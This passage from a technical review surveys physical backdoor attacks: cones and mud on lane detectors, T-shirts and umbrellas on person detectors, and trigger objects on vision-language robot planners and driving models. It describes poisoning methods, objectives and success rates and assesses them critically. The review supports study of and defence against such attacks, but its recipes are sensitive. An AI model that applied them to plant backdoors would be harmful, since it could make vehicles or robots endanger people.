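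A complete system also contains separate networks that find the face in the picture and check that it belongs to a live person rather than a printed photograph. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 combinations of these networks under 15 attacks and report that a single backdoored network can compromise the whole system. They added all their triggers digitally, including the glasses, so their results don't show how often a worn object would work as a trigger through every stage.

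Researchers continue to treat worn triggers as realistic. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes how attackers of face recognition have moved from stickers to makeup, hats and glasses. Researchers disagree more about whether an attacker could get poisoned pictures into a real system. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls this "far from feasible", since outsiders usually don't know which system they face and can't tamper with a pretrained network's training data. It proposes a specially designed mask that works on an unpoisoned network once an accomplice has enrolled while wearing it, which makes the attack closer to the toaster patch than to a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues take the threat of poisoning more seriously because companies often buy their training data and finished networks from others. A dishonest supplier wouldn't need to break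 into anything, but its backdoor would have to work on people who enrol after the network is delivered.

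## Lane detectors and object detectors

Cars and robots also need networks that output positions, rather than names as face recognition networks do. A lane detector takes an image of the road as input and returns each lane boundary as a series of points. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class such as "person" and a confidence score.

Lane detectors and object detectors learn from images in which people have marked the correct lane boundaries or object boxes. One image may have a dozen of these annotations, so instead of swapping a single label, the attacker has to choose which annotations to change and how, for example by bending a lane boundary or deleting the box around a person. Success is also harder to define, because a predicted boundary can be slightly wrong or very wrong.

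Lane and object detectors usually send the positions they find to a controller, the software that steers or brakes. To cause a crash, an attacker needs the controller to act on a wrong detection. Researchers have tested attacks by pasting triggers into stored pictures, filming real objects, and letting a backdoored network steer a moving vehicle. Only the last method can show that a wrong detection changes how a vehicle drives.

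### Two traffic cones

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, presented what they describe as the first backdoors in lane detectors. The trigger is two traffic cones close together, one upright and one fallen over, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Cones look natural on a road, and the researchers found no pair arranged this way in common traffic datasets.

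The attacker in the lane-detection attack is a data supplier or annotation company that can change a small part of the training set but has no control over training. In the simpler version, the attacker edits cones into some of the images and redraws a lane boundary in their annotations so that it leads the wrong way. As in BadNets, a model trained on this data learns to associate the trigger with the wrong output, which here is a misdirected lane boundary instead of a wrong class label.

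An inspector could see in these pictures that the lines don't follow the road. Lane detectors shrink pictures before using them, and the second version exploits this step to hide the mismatch. Some common shrinking methods calculate each pixel of the small picture from only a few pixels of the large one, so small changes to the right pixels can produce a completely different small picture.

Suppose s₀ shows a road turning right. The attacker takes another picture of a road turning left, adds the cones, and calls the result s₁ᵗ. A computer search then looks for a picture s₀* that minimises

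‖s₀* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s₀*) − s₁ᵗ‖.

The first term keeps the large picture looking like the right turn, and the second makes the shrunken picture look like the left turn with cones. The annotation still describes a right turn, which is correct for the picture an inspector sees. But the network trains on the shrunken picture, so it learns to predict a right turn when the picture shows a left turn with cones.

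The attacker has to know which method the victim uses to shrink images. Han and colleagues checked 21 open-source lane detectors and found that most used one of two methods, so an attacker could include poisoned images for each. The attacker presumably also needs to know the size of the shrunken image, which was different for each of the four networks in the experiments. These requirements weaken the claim that the attack works without any knowledge of the victim's algorithm.

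### Measuring a bent road

To measure the damage, Han and colleagues used the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel:

α = arccos[(P_sP_g · P_sP_t) / (|P_sP_g| |P_sP_t|)].

P_s is the vehicle's position, P_g is the midpoint between the far ends of the two true boundaries, and P_t is the same midpoint for the predicted boundaries. An angle α near zero means the detector is right. The lane points are positions in the camera image, so α appears to be an angle in the image, not the angle a car would turn.

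In the first version of the attack, the researchers poisoned 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%). For the second, they built the poisoned images from 100 left turns and 100 right turns. Of the four networks, SCNN classifies each pixel by whether it belongs to a boundary, LaneATT adjusts a set of candidate lines, UltraFast selects a position in each row of the image, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve.

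The table gives the average angle in degrees on 50 test pictures with cones.

| Network | No backdoor | Altered annotations, 20 pictures | Altered annotations, 100 pictures | Correct annotations, left read as right | Correct annotations, right read as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
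| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

In the first column, which serves as a control, cones alone hardly affected a clean network. Without cones, the backdoored networks were about as accurate as clean ones. Twenty poisoned pictures did nearly as much damage as a hundred on three of the four networks.

An average angle doesn't show how often the attack fails. Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but in the appendix they call the conventional success rate "very low" for every network. They explain that the conventional rate counts all the lane boundaries in a picture, while their attack changes only those of the car's own lane. This explains the low rate but not the 96% figure.

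The researchers also tested the attack in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo self-driving car. Real traffic cones triggered backdoors that had been planted using edited images. Under the second version of the attack, the unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, turned left and hit roadside trees. For the Apollo car, the paper reports wrong detections but no crash. It gives no number of runs or success rate for either vehicle, so the crash shows that a backdoor can change how a vehicle drives, but not how reliably.

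### Mud on the road or the lens

Two traffic cones grow and shift in the camera image as a car approaches, and rain or glare may also change how they look. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents BadLANE, an attack designed to cope with these changes. Its trigger is mud on the road or the camera lens.

Mud has no fixed shape, so the attacker scatters 900 brown pixels at random within a 100-by-100-pixel square and puts the square anywhere in the picture. The colours come from photographs of real mud. The network has to learn to react to a certain amount of brown, since nothing else stays the same across the poisoned pictures.

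For weather and light, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator, a second network that takes a clean road picture x and produces a trigger t_m to add to it. The generator learns by reducing

‖f(x + t_m) − f(x + t_e)‖² − λ‖f(x + t_m) − f(x)‖²,

where t_e is a patch of mud in rain, snow, sunlight or shadow, f gives the internal features that a clean lane detector extracts from a picture, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The generated trigger therefore affects the detector much as mud in that weather would, while remaining clearly different from a clean road. Most of the poisoned pictures carry generated triggers, and a few carry brown patches in simulated weather. To get f, the attacker needs to know what type of detector the victim will train, which Han and colleagues' altered annotations do not require.

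The annotations can remove all the lanes, straighten them, rotate them, or shift them sideways. In the main test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training pictures and shifted the lanes by 60 pixels. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of shifted points that the network predicts to within 20 pixels. The table compares their results with the cone attack on LaneATT.

| Test condition | Cones | Mud |
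|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Trigger moved | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Different shape | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Different size | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |

On this measure, a score of about 53% means the attack had no effect. On PolyLaneNet, a fixed white patch scored between 52.6% and 52.9% under every condition, including the one it was trained for. The cones' scores of 51% or 52% in sunlight and shadow therefore mean they failed completely. Results for disappearing lanes are easier to interpret because failed attacks score much lower there. Across the four detectors, mud averaged 91% to 97% and cones 34% to 47%.

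The comparison is somewhat biased against the cones. Han and colleagues kept them in a fixed position during training and wanted them to work only in a particular place, so their failure when moved is partly by design. Nobody tested cones pasted at random positions. Cones also outscored mud, 88% to 70%, when the trigger changed size on PolyLaneNet, although the paper claims that mud did better everywhere.

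Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately. Removing the generator lowered average scores by 5 to 10 points in changed weather and light but made little difference when the viewpoint changed, where the shapeless trigger contributed most. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 36 pictures, scores fell to between 67% and 88%, depending on the detector.

All of these tests used edited pictures, with simulated rain and snow. The physical test used a Jetbot, a small wheeled robot, on an indoor model road. A simple control program steered the robot between the lane lines that LaneATT detected. The robot drove a straight stretch at 1 km/h, 20 times in each of nine situations, and the table shows how often it left its lane.

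| Situation | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor daylight, level camera | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Indoor daylight, camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Bright light, level camera | 10% | 90% | 75% |

These 180 runs are the best evidence in this group that a physical trigger changes how a vehicle drives, because they include runs without the trigger and a count of failures. But the robot never drove past the mud with an unpoisoned detector. The stickers on the model road were the size of A4 paper, and dirt covered up to a tenth of the lens, so either might have confused such a detector too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which dirty-road patterns fooled lane detectors that had no backdoor.

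A mud trigger is also likely to activate by accident. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed close to normal, so the backdoor seldom activates by accident on dry motorways, but a victim who tested the car on a farm track might discover it quickly.

Earlier triggers were also easy to spot and sat at fixed or random positions. The attack in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) instead searches for a better position and a more natural appearance, and can make lanes disappear, shift or rotate.

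### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) made a person detector miss anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The shirt cost about $3.50 online.

The researchers filmed three volunteers wearing the blue shirt with the bear on it, and black and yellow versions of the same shirt. They then drew a box around every person in the pictures except whoever wore the blue shirt. To fit these pictures, a network has to use both the colour and the bear to treat that person as background. The 502 poisoned pictures made up about 3% of the training set.

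Making an object detector miss a person is harder than making it mislabel one, because the detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and the attack fails if even one correct box remains.

For the tests, Ma and colleagues used a phone to film 19 videos, totaling about 11,800 frames, of wearers who did not appear in the training pictures. The table covers the 17 videos of the main experiment, except one discussed below, and shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

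| Scene | Greatest distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor | 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving round the wearer | 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground outdoors | 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Entrance to a car park | 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Busy basketball court | 10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

In two further videos, shot in a canteen full of people who didn't know about the experiment, all three detectors missed the person in the blue shirt in every frame. They found the other people as usual, including those wearing the same shirt in other colours, which provides a control. When five students took turns in the blue shirt, the detectors missed whoever was wearing it. On the standard test pictures, the three detectors were not noticeably less accurate than clean ones.

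The attack failed in several ways:

- In a video of people walking away from the camera, the detectors found the wearer every time because the bear was on the front of the shirt. Ma and colleagues left this video out of the averages. They also say that the wearer reappeared when turning round in other videos, some of which score 100%, so the scores seem to count only frames where the bear was visible.
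- Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, missed the wearer in only 14% of frames. It treats an unmarked person as background, but it trains on a small random sample of background regions and so rarely sees the shirt. Ma and colleagues raised the figure to 94% by adding a training objective and forcing the network to use the wearer as a background example. An attacker who supplies only data can't do either.
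- When they retrained a backdoored CenterNet on clean pictures to recognise two more kinds of object, average success fell from 99% to 79%. In one outdoor video it fell to 53%.

Dim light and distance also made the attack less reliable. Its success rate against YOLOv3 averaged 86% at first and rose to 98% after the researchers added 50 poisoned images taken in poor light and from far away. If they chose these images after seeing where the attack had failed, the final scores on the same videos are probably a little too high.

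In earlier studies of YOLOv2, printed patches that fool detectors without a backdoor had success rates of only 17% to 64%. Ma and colleagues warn that those studies used different videos, so comparing these rates with those of backdoor attacks gives only a rough idea of how much easier a backdoor makes the task.

All these figures are now of historical interest, since YOLOv3 dates from 2018. The same is true of two later studies. The same group's *TransCAB* (2022) describes a version of the attack that leaves the annotations correct. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that success rose from 58% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 85% at 5%, but only to 90% at 50%. It also includes video of a patterned T-shirt in a corridor and on a roof.

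### Umbrellas and mugs

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the arrangement of two objects as the trigger. The detector makes errors when a person holds an umbrella overhead. The top of the person's bounding box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie within the umbrella box's width.

The attacker only needs to edit the annotations and leaves the pictures unchanged. A short program searches the training set for pairs of boxes that meet these conditions, then either changes "person" to "stop sign" or deletes the person's box. Of 118,287 training pictures, 1,779 qualified, which is a poisoning rate of 1.5%. The attack needed a rate of at least 0.9%, so the arrangement has to be fairly common in the victim's data.

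Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv3 and the 2023 model YOLOv8 on nine phone videos. In six, the person held the umbrella steady while the light, angle and distance varied.

| | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Person read as a stop sign, steady umbrella | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Person missed, steady umbrella | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Person read as a stop sign, moving umbrella | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Person missed, moving umbrella | 95.4% | 95.9% |

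The attack still worked at 17 metres and from behind, where the T-shirt had failed. It also misfired when the umbrella was not in the right position. The false alarm rate in such frames averaged between 0.5% and 3.9%, but in one video YOLOv8 wrongly detected a stop sign in 11% of them. Most of the errors in that video came when the boxes only just met or only just missed the conditions.

Pedestrians would set off this backdoor whenever it rained, which is a bigger problem for the attacker. If the 5,000 standard test pictures contain umbrellas at the same rate as the training set, about 75 of them meet the conditions. The detectors' overall accuracy fell by less than one point, but a user who tested the car in wet weather would probably notice the backdoor.

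Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, studied DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to relate every part of a picture to every other part. They began with a simple patch that always sat in the same corner during training. In one test, it changed the detected class 85% of the time in that corner, but only about 4% of the time on average when they moved it around the picture. In a separate test of patch size, the success rate fell from 87% with a patch 50 pixels wide to 70% when they doubled the width, and to below 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels.

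Liu and colleagues' solution is close to what Xue and colleagues did for faces. Liu's team photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into the training pictures at random sizes and positions. They report a 70.81% improvement in average success across positions over earlier attacks. Their attacker trains the whole model and poisons 30% or 70% of the pictures, far more than an annotation company could change unnoticed. Because they pasted the mug in digitally, these measurements don't show how well the detector would respond to a real one.

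According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that detector backdoors with artificial triggers worked poorly on real objects such as traffic signs. They improved the results by adding pictures of real triggers to the training data.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

| Attack | Edited pictures | Filmed tests | Moving vehicle | Did driving change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
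| Cones (Han and colleagues) | Average error of 16° to 35° | Wrong lanes on real roads, no rate given | Two vehicles, number of runs not given | Yes, one vehicle hit trees |
| Mud (Zhang and colleagues) | Average of 83% to 95%, where about 53% means no effect | No separate test | 180 runs by a small robot | Yes, in 75% to 95% of runs with mud |
| T-shirt (Ma and colleagues) | No success rate given | 83% to 100% per video, one-stage detectors with the bear visible | None | Not tested |
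| Umbrella (Zhao and colleagues) | No success rate given | 92% to 100% per video | None | Not tested |

Lane detectors affect driving more directly than object detectors do, because lane-keeping software steers by the detected boundaries. If those bend to the left, the car tends to go left. But the false detection has to last long enough to affect the steering. At 1 km/h, the Jetbot moved 28 centimetres per second and had time to follow the false lines. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres per second and might pass a patch of mud before its steering had changed much. Dirt on the lens stays in view, so it is the more worrying trigger at speed, although it worked less often in the tests.

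A filmed test can't show how a detection error affects later images, because the camera's path doesn't depend on what the detector reports. When the detector steers a car, a wrong turn changes what the camera sees next. The trigger may leave the frame, letting the car recover, or the car may drift until the camera can no longer see the true lane.

Missing a person affects driving only if the car would otherwise have braked or steered away. Ma and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that ignores everyone in a particular company's uniform, but they didn't connect their detector to a controller. People in their T-shirt videos stood at most 10 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road even if it brakes instantly, so the detector would have to miss the wearer from further away than in those videos. The umbrella videos reach 17 metres, which is barely enough at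 that speed and too short on a faster road.

Many driving systems also track pedestrians from frame to frame and combine cameras with radar or lidar. Either method could keep a pedestrian in the car's plan after one camera loses them, though tracking can't help with someone the detector never found. None of these experiments tested a backdoored detector in a full system of this kind at road speed. Detection and action are more closely linked in driving systems that use a vision-language model to choose the manoeuvre.

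## Robots and driving systems built on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Such models have learned from the internet what mugs and pedestrians look like, which makes them attractive for controlling machines. In some driving systems, the model recommends a manoeuvre in words and conventional software carries it out. Some household robots use the model as a planner that picks the next action, such as "grasp" or "open", from a list. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movements of a robot arm directly.

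### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose somebody tells a robot arm to pick up a tin of alphabet soup and place it in a basket. At each step, the VLA receives the current camera image and the instruction, and outputs seven numbers:

a = [Δp_x, Δp_y, Δp_z, Δr_x, Δr_y, Δr_z, g].

The first three numbers set how far the gripper moves along each axis, the next three set how far it rotates, and g opens or closes it. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

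OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, describes each robot movement with seven numbers, which it produces one at a time, much as a language model produces words. Another model, π0, starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several rounds until they describe a movement, a method called flow matching.

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by fine-tuning a vision-language model, which means training it further, on recorded demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task. Each demonstration contains the camera images, the instruction and the person's movements, and the model learns to copy the movements. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that many of these studies use, has 50 demonstrations of each task.

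Training on demonstrations is ordinary supervised learning, so there are no rewards to falsify. An attacker can instead add false demonstrations to the data or supply a model that already contains a backdoor.

### Making the robot fail

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) assumes outsourced training, as in BadNets. The attacker controls the whole process and only wants the robot to fail when it sees the trigger. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

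The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker retrains the part of the network that processes images by minimising

(1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(x_i) − f_ref(x_i)‖² − α · (1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(x_i′) − f_θ(x_i)‖².

Here x_i is an ordinary image, x_i′ is the same image with the trigger, f_ref and f_θ give the features that the original and altered networks extract, and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images as they were, and the second pushes the features of triggered images away from those of ordinary ones. This stage lowered the cosine similarity between the two sets of features from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

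In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the network on clean demonstrations. The rest therefore never learns to handle the unusual features that the trigger produces. When the red mug appears, the arm typically starts normally, but its errors build up until it misses the object.

On LIBERO, OpenVLA with the backdoor completed 93% to 100% of tasks without a trigger and 0% to 5% with one. A clean OpenVLA completed 93% to 98% with the same triggers in view, so trigger objects such as the mug and the stick don't cause the failures by themselves. The attacker trains on every image both with and without the trigger, so there is no poisoning rate in the usual sense.

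Data poisoning works much better on vision-language-action models (VLAs) when the false demonstrations have a clear purpose than when they show random movements, which give a network nothing consistent to copy. Zhou, Tie and colleagues argue that ordinary data poisoning doesn't work on VLAs, but they paired the pixel block with random movements. When they mixed the results into the training data, the robot failed every task, with or without the trigger.

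### Making the robot pick up a different object

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor solely by adding demonstrations to the training data. Their attack, GoBA, requires no access to the model or its training process. The attacker could publish a poisoned dataset online or work for a company that collects demonstrations.

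The trigger is a box with a toxic-material label. In each false demonstration, the operator picks up the box and places it on the right side of the table, while the recorded instruction still asks for something else, such as putting the soup in the basket. At the main poisoning rate of 10%, there are about five false demonstrations for every 50 real ones.

The table gives results for LIBERO's four task groups. The "normal tasks" columns show how often the backdoored robot followed its instructions when the box was absent, with the clean model's figure in brackets. The "attacker's goal" columns show how often it moved the box to the right place when the box was present.

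| Task group | π0: normal tasks | π0: attacker's goal | OpenVLA: normal tasks | OpenVLA: attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 87.3% (85.2%) | 97.9% | 58.9% (53.7%) | 59.6% |
| Different goals | 95.5% (95.8%) | 97.0% | 80.5% (79.2%) | 53.0% |
| Different objects | 99.1% (98.8%) | 98.1% | 92.9% (88.4%) | 63.1% |
| Different layouts | 97.5% (96.8%) | 95.1% | 86.0% (84.7%) | 57.9% |

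With the box present, OpenVLA failed its assigned task 98.9% of the time on average but achieved the attacker's goal only 58.4% of the time. In most of the other runs, it reached for the box but either failed to pick it up or failed to put it in the right place. Counting only failed tasks, as BadVLA's measure does, would make the attacker's control over the robot look almost complete.

The attack also needs few false demonstrations. In a separate test, the robot achieved the attacker's goal in 84.9% of runs at a 10% poisoning rate and 66.5% at 2%, which is one false demonstration per task. At 1%, only half the tasks had a false demonstration. The backdoor worked only on those, and the overall success rate fell to 22.9%. One false demonstration could plant the backdoor in a task, but the backdoor didn't spread to tasks with other instructions, so an attacker with so little data would have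 to guess which instructions the victim will use.

In further tests on OpenVLA, the trigger was a packet of cookies. The attack worked about as well with a packet one-tenth as wide, provided the packet was the same size in training and testing. When the sizes differed, the backdoor generally failed, although a robot trained on an enlarged packet also responded to the normal one. A robot trained on the original packaging still reached the attacker's goal 56.5% of the time when the packet was covered in random noise instead.

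### Why several steps are harder than one

*TMT* (2026) shows how three backdoors affect the same simulated task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. Under an attack called DropVLA, the arm approaches an object, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task. Under GoBA, the arm approaches the toxic box, grasps it and carries it away.

Opening the gripper takes only one wrong output at the right moment, while moving the box takes a series of correct movements, each depending on the result of the last. If a plan has nine steps and the robot independently gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the plan only 63% of the time. The robot also has to recover from small mistakes, which it may not have learned to do if every false demonstration went smoothly.

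GoBA's results with other objects show that the robot's skill can limit the attack even when the trigger works. When the trigger was a knife, which is hard to grasp, OpenVLA started on the attacker's goal but failed to finish it in 59.0% of runs, and finished it in only 25.6%.

A trigger can also interfere with later steps. When Zhou, Xiao and colleagues put two extra packets of cookies on the table, one of them close to the original, the success rate fell from 62.3% to 27.2%. In many of the failures, the arm picked up the original packet and then stopped moving. The researchers suggest that the nearby packet made the model act as if the packet in its gripper were still on the table.

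Later attacks try to control a whole movement while poisoning less data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), for example, claims trajectory-level backdoors with 1% poisoning.

### A knife on the sofa

A planner that picks named actions doesn't have to control every joint, so an attacker can try to make it follow a longer plan. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into planners for simulated household robots. In the OmniGibson simulator, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the robot abandons its task to put the knife on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the other simulator, the trigger is a vase, which the robot picks up and drops on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

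The attacker trains the model and publishes it as an ordinary download. The first stage of training mixes normal demonstrations with false ones. In the false ones, a planner carries out an ordinary task until a knife comes into view, then a simple program takes over and moves the knife. The false steps made up about a quarter to a half of this data, depending on the model and the simulator.

After this stage alone, the robot often started the attacker's plan when no knife or vase was in view. The false demonstrations differ from the normal ones in many ways besides the trigger, including the rooms and tasks, so the model can learn to associate the wrong features with the attacker's plan.

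The second stage uses pairs of near-identical scenes. The attacker takes the moment when the knife first appears, removes the knife from the simulated room, and replays the same earlier actions. This gives two images with the same history, one with the knife and one without. In the first, training favours the malicious action over the normal one, and in the second it favours the normal action. The training minimises

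L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(a_w) / π_ref(a_w)] − β log [π_θ(a_l) / π_ref(a_l)] ) − α log π_θ(a_w) / |a_w|.

a_w is the preferred action for the image, and a_l is the other one. π_θ gives the probability of an action under the model in training, and π_ref gives it under a frozen copy from the first stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the model has to separate the two actions. The first term falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the other. The last term, weighted by α, keeps the preferred action's own probability high, and |a_w| is that action's length in tokens, the small units of text the model produces.

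The next table compares the first stage alone with both stages together. Each rate comes from 100 test situations, either all with the trigger or all without it.

| Model and trigger | False activation: first stage | False activation: both stages | Attack success: first stage | Attack success: both stages | Normal tasks: no backdoor | Normal tasks: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% | 0% | 47.6% | 77.9% | 17% | 18% |
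| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% | 0% | 40.2% | 59.2% | 32% | 34% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 74.1% | 19% | 23% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% | 0% | 69.0% | 80.8% | 24% | 26% |

The paired scenes eliminated false activation in these tests, although zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They also made the attack more successful, but they weren't enough without the first stage, which uses full demonstrations to teach the model how to carry out a plan. When Zhan and colleagues skipped that stage, Qwen2-VL still learned from the pairs to recognise almost perfectly when to switch to the knife plan, but it completed the plan only 58% to 68% of the time and completed only 3% or 4% of its normal tasks.

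The robots were much better at the attacker's task than at their normal tasks, probably because the attacker's task was always the same while the normal tasks varied widely. They completed only 17% to 34% of their normal tasks, which is too low for home use, so the attack might work quite differently on a more capable system.

The knife experiments also made the trigger easier to recognise, because OmniGibson draws a labelled box around each relevant object in the camera image. Images from a real kitchen wouldn't have these boxes. The vase experiments didn't have them either, and Zhan and colleagues say that small or partly hidden vases were a common cause of failure.

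The false-activation tests used rooms without a knife or vase, but most kitchens contain knives, so a victim who tried the robot in an ordinary kitchen could discover the backdoor within minutes. The image pairs also don't teach the model to tell a knife from a fork, since they only contrast a scene that has a knife with one that doesn't. The model's written reasoning might also reveal the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues count a false activation when that reasoning contains statements such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law."

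The third model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was harder to backdoor. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support training on pairs of images, so they could use only the first stage. At first the attack never succeeded, even when half the data was malicious. After extra training focused on the moment the trigger appears, it succeeded 32.4% of the time with the knife and 55.8% with the vase, with false activation rates of 10.0% and 19.5%.

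### A pedestrian with a red balloon

If a driving system relies on a model's recommendations, an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, imagine a dishonest supplier whose model recommends sudden acceleration when a pedestrian is holding a red balloon. They also tested sudden braking as the target behaviour, and traffic cones, footballs, roses and fire hydrants as triggers.

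The researchers started with 3,000 images from nuScenes, a collection of pictures taken from cars on real roads, and used an image-editing model to add the trigger to each one. The original driving model then described the safe action for each edited picture, and a language model rewrote that answer to recommend the dangerous action. The training set also included the 3,000 unedited pictures with the driving model's normal answers. These pictures serve the same purpose as the scenes without a knife in BEAT.

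Ni and colleagues tested how much each part contributed on the model LLaVA-1.5, using footballs and balloons as triggers. The ranges cover both triggers and both dangerous actions.

| Training data | Attack success | Dangerous advice without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers and unedited pictures | 65% to 83% | 0.3% to 1.1% |
| One fixed answer and unedited pictures | 95% to 97% | 35% to 83% |
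| Rewritten answers, no unedited pictures | 98% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Without the unedited pictures, the model gave the dangerous advice almost every time, so its near-perfect success rate means very little. Using one fixed sentence as the answer caused a similar problem. Ni and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the sentence and produced it regardless of the picture.

Across all five triggers, the full method succeeded on 58% to 89% of edited pictures with LLaVA-1.5, and on 57% to 79% with a second model, MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5 also gave the dangerous advice on 0.3% to 3.7% of pictures without a trigger. MiniGPT-4 had a lower rate for sudden acceleration, between 0% and 0.3%. If a car's system asked for advice once a second, an error rate of 1% would mean one dangerous recommendation every 100 seconds on average, which a victim would probably notice during a test drive.

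Ni and colleagues then tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, taken at various distances and locations. The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of them, and was more likely to miss the trigger in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. As with road signs and faces, a backdoor planted with edited pictures responded to real objects. But nobody connected the model to a car, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planning software would have acted on the recommendation or whether emergency braking would have stopped the car.

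*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack that combines graffiti with triggers in the model's text input, including text in other languages. It reports an average success rate of 90% with no false activations at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. A passer-by could easily paint graffiti beside a road but couldn't easily change the text that a car's software sends to its model.

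### Simulated objects and real ones

All the published tests of GoBA took place in the LIBERO simulator, so the toxic box was a computer graphic, although the paper's title refers to "physical objects" and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the attack's triggers as tangible. BadVLA's mug and stick and BEAT's knife and vase were also simulated. A simulated object is a better test than a patch pasted at a fixed position in the image, because its appearance can change as the robot or the object moves. But the simulator controls the lighting, the camera and the object's exact size, and GoBA usually failed when the size changed.

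The difference probably matters, since older attacks did much worse on Huang and colleagues' real wheeled robot than in other groups' simulations. Some of the newer work on VLAs does use real equipment:

- *AttackVLA* (2025) introduces BackdoorVLA, which makes a robot carry out a long series of movements chosen by the attacker. It reports high success rates both in simulation and on a real Franka arm, so it is a closer test of GoBA's central claim than GoBA's own experiments.
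- *FlowHijack* (2026) uses ordinary arrangements as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and shows examples in LIBERO and on a Franka arm. Such triggers look innocent, but people leave drawers open all the time.
- *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the position of the robot arm as the trigger instead of an object. It trained models on 100 real recordings for each of five tasks, with a poisoning rate of 10%. It counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task, so its success rates aren't comparable with those for a chosen goal.

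### Whether the user's own training removes the backdoor

Users who download a VLA often fine-tune it for their own robots and tasks. This training might remove a backdoor they never knew was there.

Further training on clean data worked as a defence against two of the attacks. Zhan and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on normal demonstrations cut the BEAT attack's success rate to 0%. Ni and colleagues took a driving model whose backdoor was triggered by a football and retrained it on up to 3,000 clean images, and the attack's success rate fell as low as 0%. Both groups argue that this defence costs too much for many users. That may be true for a company that buys a finished driving model, but the argument is less convincing for robots that need fine-tuning anyway.

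BadVLA's backdoor survived fine-tuning on new tasks. Zhou, Tie and colleagues planted it in a model trained for one group of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned that model for each of the other groups. The fine-tuned models completed between 70% and 100% of the new tasks without the trigger, but the published attack scores imply that they still completed none with the trigger in view.

The most likely reason for the difference is the backdoor's location in the network. In BEAT's open-source models and in LLaVA-1.5, the attackers left the image-processing part frozen and trained the language part, which further fine-tuning is likely to change. BadVLA's backdoor is in the image-processing part. If the user's training leaves that part frozen, as the attacker's second stage does, the backdoor should survive. A backdoor that only has to make the robot fail may also be easier to preserve than one that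 has to produce a nine-step plan.
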